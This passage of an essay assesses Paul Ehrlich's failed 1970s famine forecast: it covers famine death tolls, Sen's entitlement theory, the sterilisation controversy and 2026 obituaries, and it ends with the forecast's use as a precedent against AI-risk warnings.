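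Bangladesh in 1974 came closest to what Ehrlich had described. It was poor and crowded, and floods set off a famine that killed between 500,000 and 1.5 million people. Ehrlich had thought that Bangladesh, then East Pakistan, might go without help under his version of triage. The World Peace Foundation lists the floods, the legacy of civil war and an American cut-off of food aid among the causes. Yet the country had about as much food per person as before.

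In Ethiopia, drought and the failure of relief killed 200,000 to 500,000 people between 1972 and 1975. Estimates of deaths in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, between 1969 and 1974 range from almost none to 101,000. The higher estimate comes from American public health researchers and covers only nomads.

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that governed Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused a famine there. It forced people onto collective farms and used starvation to kill. Estimates of the famine deaths range from 1.2 to 2 million.

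Famine deaths in the 1970s total about 6.6 million, a thirtieth of Ehrlich's minimum, using the highest credible estimate for each of these famines. The total includes smaller famines in Somalia, East Timor and the Chinese province of Henan, and counts all of Biafra's dead as 1970s deaths.

### Starving where there is food

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen even where there is enough of it. He used the term "exchange entitlement" for what a person can get on the market in return for labour or possessions. A labourer who spends his whole wage on rice can buy only half as much when the price doubles, however much rice is in the warehouses. In a drought, many herders may sell animals at the same time, which pushes down the price of livestock just as grain becomes more expensive.

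Bangladesh fits this account well. The economist Martin Ravallion argued that the floods led people to expect a shortage, so buyers panicked, traders held rice back and the price soared. Price differences between regions also widened, a sign that rice was not moving to where people needed it most. Other economists think traders were betting that the government would run out of money to hold prices down. Neither explanation requires a fall in the harvest. In Maharashtra the harvest did fail, but public works gave people wages to buy food.

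Sen's account is a serious problem for Ehrlich's method of comparing population growth with growth in food production. That comparison would not have predicted the famines in Bangladesh in 1974 or in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Harvests still matter, because a larger crop lowers the price of grain and lets poor labourers buy more of it.

De Waal and colleagues go further than Sen. They write that population growth plays no part in causing famine, and that their data easily refute the idea that better farming, cheaper food or more food aid is the way to prevent it. A list of famines cannot establish this, because it leaves out every famine that cheap grain or food aid prevented, and Bihar may have been one. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Data Matters!* (2025), De Waal more cautiously finds "no simple link" between population growth and famine. The record supports that finding,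 as world population has more than doubled since 1968 while famine deaths have fallen.

In 1999, Sen also claimed that there had never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy. Elections give a government a reason to act, and a free press makes hunger hard to hide. Herre and colleagues tested the claim against the World Peace Foundation's list and found one large famine in a democracy between 1870 and 2023, in north-eastern Nigeria from 2016 to 2019, during the war with the armed group Boko Haram.

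Whether Sen's claim holds depends on how many deaths count as a famine. Maharashtra is a counterexample if Dyson and Maharatna are right about the 130,000 deaths and that number is enough. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer pointed out in 2007 that droughts have killed smaller numbers of people in several democracies, and that an elected government can gain votes by neglecting a hungry minority and spending the money on others. Famines also happen mostly in very poor countries, and few of those have been democracies for long, so the lack of famines in democracies may partly reflect their wealth. India is the best evidence for Sen's claim because it was both poor and democratic.

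### The forecast and the world death rate

Ehrlich's minimum of 20 million starvation deaths a year would have added four or five deaths per 1,000 people to the world death rate. The crude death rate was 13.2 per 1,000 in 1965–70, according to the United Nations estimates reproduced in meddic's *death rate*. Ehrlich's forecast implied that it would rise to 17 or 18 in the 1970s, roughly its level in the late 1950s. Instead it fell to 11.4 in 1970–75 and 10.7 in 1975–80.

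The world's average death rate can fall even during a major famine. China's famine added only about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 people to the world rate when averaged over 1955–65, and the rate still fell. But the death rate from all other causes would have had to halve within a few years, from about 12 per 1,000 to 6, to mask 20 million starvation deaths a year in the 1970s, and it did not.

The crude death rate also depends on age, since a young population has fewer deaths than an old one with the same health care. Age cannot explain the forecast's failure, because the world's age structure changes slowly. The world's population has since aged, which by itself raises the rate, yet INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, gives a projected rate of 7.7 for 2026.

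### The 300 million

In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended the book by writing that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and related disease since 1968. In a letter to the *New York Times* quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, Paul Ehrlich wrote that "conservatively 200 million people have starved to death". In an interview quoted by The Unbroken Window (2011), he put deaths from starvation and related diseases at 200 to 400 million and asked how wrong he had been.

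The 300 million deaths cover 41 years, while the forecast was about the 1970s. They average 7.3 million a year, a little over a third of the 20 million that Ehrlich had predicted as a minimum. At his baseline of 3.5 million deaths a year, about 144 million people would have starved in 41 years. So 300 million deaths would mean only that the annual average had roughly doubled while the population also nearly doubled. Ehrlich had also called 3.5 million a minimum, and if the true number in 1968 was already 7 million, there was almost no increase.

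Famines account for very little of the 300 million total. The World Peace Foundation lists about 8 million famine deaths between 1968 and 2009, less than 3% of that number. The rest would have to come from chronic undernourishment. Including those deaths is reasonable, since Ehrlich also called them starvation in 1968, but their number depends heavily on how they are defined. Our World in Data reports almost half a million deaths a year in the 1990s from a lack of calories or protein alone.

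The Ehrlichs' figure may be a fair estimate of worldwide deaths from hunger over four decades, but it isn't evidence that the catastrophe they predicted for the 1970s took place.

### Hunger and famine in 2026

In the 2011 interview, Ehrlich also said that half a billion of the world's 3.5 billion people were hungry when he wrote the book, and that about a billion of 7 billion were hungry in 2011. By those figures, the number of hungry people had doubled while their share of the population stayed at one in seven. The share is now lower. Five United Nations agencies estimate that 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to WFP's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). At a United Nations briefing, officials gave a range of 608 to 696 million. The share has fallen for three years in a row, from 8.6% in 2022. Politis'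 *Global Hunger Falls for Third Year But 645m People Still Went Hungry* (2026) reports that much of the improvement came from India, which the Paddocks had judged beyond saving. In Africa, about one person in five is still undernourished.

De Waal hoped in the 2000s that famine was about to disappear, but deaths in great famines have since risen again, mostly in wars.

The United Nations relies on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of aid and health agencies, to identify famines as they happen. To classify a famine, the IPC requires that at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of people are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day. That death rate equals 73 per 1,000 people a year, more than nine times the present world average. The IPC measures severity in a particular place, so it can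 identify famines far too small for the World Peace Foundation's list.

Sudan has been at war since 2023. In May 2026 about 19.5 million people there, two in five, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse (WFP, *Risk of Famine persists*, 2026). Of these, 135,000 were in the most severe category (Associated Press, *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says*, 2026). The World Peace Foundation's list includes Sudan's famine but gives no death toll.

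Food supply is part of the problem in Sudan. An El Niño drought has hit about half the country, and in October the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan. A survey of two camps for displaced people in South Darfur found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, according to allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026). But the war had displaced these people before the drought, and insecurity, restricted access and a lack of money now keep aid from reaching them. When Maharashtra had a severe drought in 1972, the government was at peace and could hire millions of people there so that they could buy food.

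The IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate in August 2025. Gaza depends on food from outside. Food was available across the border, but Israel restricted its entry during the war with Hamas. A shortage of farmland or a failed harvest is an even less plausible explanation for this famine.

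## How the forecast has been judged and used, 1971–2026

By 1971 *The Population Bomb* had sold more than two million copies and been reprinted 20 times, according to The Conversation. Ehrlich became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a campaign group in Washington, and appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, a late-night American television programme. He revised the book in 1971 and 1978, so the sentence critics quote most often exists in more than one version.

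### The later editions

The first edition placed the hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s. Ehrlich revised this to "in the 1970s and 1980s" but still claimed that no crash programme could prevent them. By 1971 India was very nearly self-sufficient in food, and in that year's edition Ehrlich also dropped his remark that no informed person he had met expected this to happen by then.

Spreading the 200 million deaths over two decades lowers the forecast from 20 million a year to 10 million, but the total is still too high. The World Peace Foundation lists fewer than 6 million famine deaths for the 1970s and 1980s together.

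Between the first edition and the revision, Ehrlich's public statements became more extreme. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) quotes his 1970 statement that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. That is one to two billion deaths in a world of about 3.7 billion people, and five to ten times the minimum implied by the book. He said on television the same year that the planet's capacity to sustain humanity would break down in about 15 years, as Defant (2026) recounts in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*. In 1968 Ehrlich could fairly say that nobody knew what the new seeds would do, but in 1970 he raised the death toll after three good Indian wheat harvests.

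Ehrlich's critics often conflate these statements. RealClearMarkets (2026), for example, attributes two later claims to the 1968 book. The "1970s–1980s" dating comes from the revised text, and the figure of 65 million Americans comes from an imagined history Ehrlich wrote for *The Progressive* in 1970.

### The Ehrlichs' reassessment in 2009

In their 2009 essay *The Population Bomb Revisited*, which gives the figure of 300 million hunger deaths, Paul and Anne Ehrlich admitted some mistakes but defended the book as a whole.

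The Ehrlichs conceded that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, and many critics also use it to explain why the forecast failed. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) attributes the failure largely to the rise in farm productivity. The economist Noah Smith, in his Noahpinion essay *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, credits scientists who developed new technology and governments that adopted it.

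The concession is true, but it leaves out the worse mistake, which was announcing the outcome before anyone could evaluate the new grains. It also implies that hundreds of millions would have starved without the seeds, which nobody has shown. Gollin and colleagues' estimates for a ten-year delay in introducing them do not support that claim, though a model of incomes and births might not capture a sudden famine.

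The Ehrlichs called the three scenarios a tactical error, because readers took them for predictions. The Canadian journalist Dan Gardner, who interviewed Ehrlich for *Future Babble* (2010), a book about failed predictions, thought this defence applied a double standard. Ehrlich took credit for passages that resembled later events, such as the AIDS epidemic and global warming, but disowned those that didn't. The resemblance to AIDS was weak, since Ehrlich had expected disease to spread through crowded and starving populations. Gardner attributed Ehrlich's attitude to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the evidence contradicts, which people often relieve by reinterpreting the evidence. An interviewer can't really establish that, but the double standard is easier to check because the passages are in print.

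The Ehrlichs wrote in the essay that the book's most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic" about the future. They meant that it gave too little weight to dangers such as climate disruption. This may be a sound criticism of a 1968 book about the environment, but it doesn't defend the famine forecast, because warming in the twenty-first century has no bearing on whether the famines predicted for the 1970s occurred.

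Ehrlich held to this position for the rest of his life. He said in a 2015 documentary, which Defant cites, that a rewritten version would sound "even more apocalyptic", and in 2018 he called the collapse of civilisation within decades a "near certainty". After an appearance on *60 Minutes* revived the old criticisms, he replied, "If I'm always wrong so is science", according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* (2026). He argued that peers had reviewed his work, including *The Population Bomb*. Reviewers can catch errors in an argument, but they could not check in advance whether his predictions for the 1970s would come true. At 90 he was a little milder, saying he would "give different emphasis to" some things in the book, according to the Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science and speaking his mind*.

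### Did the warning prevent the famine?

The Ehrlichs also suggested in 2009 that the book's warnings may have helped lower birth rates. Some defenders go further and treat the forecast as self-defeating, meaning that it failed because people acted on it. A flood warning can fail in the same way if it leads a town to raise its levee.

The book cannot have prompted the increase in the food supply, because Borlaug had already bred his wheat and India had already bought the seed when it appeared, and the first big harvest was coming in.

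Earlier fears of famine have a much better claim than Ehrlich's forecast to have helped prevent hunger, because they led people to fund plant breeders. In 1951 advisers to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the Mexican programme, wrote a report on the world food problem that treated hunger in Asia as both a human disaster and an opening for communism. The foundation then extended its crop research to Asia and, with the Ford Foundation, set up the International Rice Research Institute in 1960. Ehrlich began warning of famine later, and he advised against sending more grain to India.

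The prologue is another problem for the defence. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve *in spite of* any crash programme, so if a programme did prevent those deaths, he was wrong about that too. By contrast, the warning in the flood example is that the town will flood unless someone raises the levee.

Lower birth rates could not have averted the forecast famines of the 1970s either, as Ehrlich accepted. If readers all over the world had immediately had fewer children in 1968, enough to cut population growth from 2% a year to 1.8%, the world would have had about 2% fewer people ten years later. The missing people would all have been small children, who eat little.

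The book could have had more effect over a longer period, but this is hard to establish because the American birth rate had already been falling since the late 1950s and the contraceptive pill had gone on sale in 1960. The book was a bestseller and Ehrlich was often on television, so it probably persuaded some people not to have a third child, but there is no good estimate of how many.

### The sterilisation charge

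The most serious accusation against the book is that it did harm. Smithsonian magazine says that it "triggered a wave of repression around the world". Jerusalem Demsas (2026) makes the case about India in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writing that the mass starvation Ehrlich predicted never came, "but the policies he advocated for did". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in June 1975, and her son Sanjay drove a government campaign that sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976–77. Officials sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation.

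Ehrlich clearly advocated compulsory sterilisation in India, but the evidence that his book caused the campaign is much weaker. India had had an official birth control programme since 1952. By official Indian figures, the programme carried out about 1.8 million sterilisations in the year to March 1968, before the book went on sale. Ehrlich took the proposal for compulsion from Sripati Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister responsible for family planning.

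Foreign pressure on India also began before the book. The 1966 revision of Public Law 480 directed the American president to consider what countries receiving food aid were doing about population growth. *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* describes how governments, foundations, the World Bank and the United Nations invested heavily in family planning after the Second World War, often with strong support from demographers. They argued that poor countries needed lower fertility to grow richer, an argument that, unlike Ehrlich's, doesn't depend on famine.

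To show that the book mattered in India, a historian would need evidence such as a minister citing it, or an aid official changing India's terms after reading it. Demsas relies on timing, since Ehrlich called for a policy before it was adopted. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), published in *Nature*, makes the milder claim that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth "influenced oppressive policies" in parts of the world. This is more plausible, because a famous scientist who says in print that coercion is justified makes it easier for officials to use it, even if they already meant to.

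The campaign may not even have achieved its aim. Smith finds no discernible change in the slow decline of India's fertility after the mass sterilisations. He also notes that China's fertility had already dropped steeply before the one-child policy.

Ehrlich's defenders and accusers both depend on the claim that the book changed what people did about births. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and anyone who credits the book with smaller families because of its sales and fame should, on the same evidence, also blame it partly for the coercion.

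### The obituaries of 2026

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) described him as a prolific researcher whose bestseller "predicted dire consequences" of population growth. In *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, Bill Kovarik (2026) wrote sympathetically of a man who thought scientists had a duty to speak out, but acknowledged that his worst predictions had failed. Mongabay (2026) called him a careful field naturalist whose predictions made him "a lightning rod".

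Others were hostile. Reason titled its obituary *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). It points out that most people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, and that the United Nations expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080. *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful* (Moss, 2026) contrasts Ehrlich's fears with the efforts of countries such as Singapore and South Korea to raise their birth rates. These trends weaken his long-run argument, which assumed that population would keep doubling. They have less bearing on his forecast for the 1970s, which had already failed.

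The *New York Times* called Ehrlich's predictions "premature" in the subheading of its obituary, and RealClearMarkets attacked the newspaper for suggesting that he had merely been ahead of his time. Some admirers believe that he was. *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), published online by MAHB, an organisation that Ehrlich founded, includes a tribute titled "Paul Ehrlich was early, not wrong". In another, Mike Hamilton says that Ehrlich was right about "the fundamental relationship between a growing human enterprise and a finite biosphere", though not about every timeline. But the famine forecast was largely a claim about timing. Almost everyone agrees that a finite planet can't feed an endlessly growing population. Ehrlich's distinctive claim was that the limit would arrive within about ten years, and he based his advice to abandon India on it.

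The argument resumed on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a prestigious scientific journal, published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Demsas replied on 3 December. She wrote that a reader of the tribute would take him for a butterfly researcher who happened to be interested in people too. She objected that it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, which said that critics disliked the book's tone and its "failed predictions" of famine (quotation marks in the original). She compared it with the journal's tributes to Stephen Hawking and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work later researchers tested and largely confirmed.

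The quotation marks may only show that the phrase is the critics', but the predictions failed, and a scientific journal could have said so directly. Demsas is right about this, and right to object that the tribute leaves out forced sterilisation. Her title goes too far, though, because Ehrlich won major prizes for his research on how butterflies and plants evolve together, and his population forecast was close. He expected the population to grow from 3.5 billion to 7 billion in 35 to 37 years, and it took about 43.

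### The book as a precedent

People who doubt other warnings often cite Ehrlich. Defant begins a survey of environmental alarms with him and the Paddocks, then moves on to sea levels, extinctions and wildfires. Since 2023 several writers have also cited him to argue against warnings about artificial intelligence.

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) opens with Ehrlich's words "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and suggests that a reader might attribute them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had just written in *Time* that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The essay calls Ehrlich a "similarly clueless, similarly obstinate prognosticator". *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb among imminent catastrophes, "none of which ever occurred", and says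 of those who warn about AI that "the question is not whether they are right, since they are not". In September 2026, Issues & Insights compared Ehrlich's 1970 forecast with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic. Its editors wrote that they would be concerned "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" of this kind before.

Someone would need to know how often warnings of a given type fail to infer from past failures that a new one will probably fail too. That means collecting such warnings, including those that came true, and counting the failures. One famous failure or a list made up only of failures can't supply the rate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this kind of count for political and economic forecasts, scoring the predictions of 284 experts over about two decades. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew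 on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones. Gardner used these results to make sense of Ehrlich, who fits them well. They give some reason to discount a famous forecaster with a single theory on any subject, but they can't show that a particular danger is unreal.

Lists of failed warnings also leave out the ones that came true. The CSIS article mocks a pundit who warned in 2019 of a coming pandemic that would quickly kill "tens of millions of people", on the grounds that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was roughly right. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so a record of failed ones is weaker evidence against such forecasts than it first appears. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich's forecast,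 because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted and recorded them.

The NESS argues that Ehrlich's earlier failure doesn't make his later warnings wrong, but is a reason for scepticism, because he may still be working from the same false premise. That reason applies much less to people with other premises. Ehrlich's forecast depended on grain harvests falling behind population, and good harvests refuted it. Indian wheat yields have no bearing on Yudkowsky's argument, which is about whether people can control a machine more capable than they are.

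The comparison is more useful as a check on method. Ehrlich gave a death toll without showing how he had reached it, and he ruled out every remedy while admitting that he couldn't evaluate the best one. Readers can look for the same faults in warnings about AI. When Yudkowsky says flatly, "There is no plan," they can ask how he has assessed the plans that others propose. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a weaker claim than Ehrlich's "will" and much harder to refute, because people surviving past 2030 wouldn't prove that there had been no danger.
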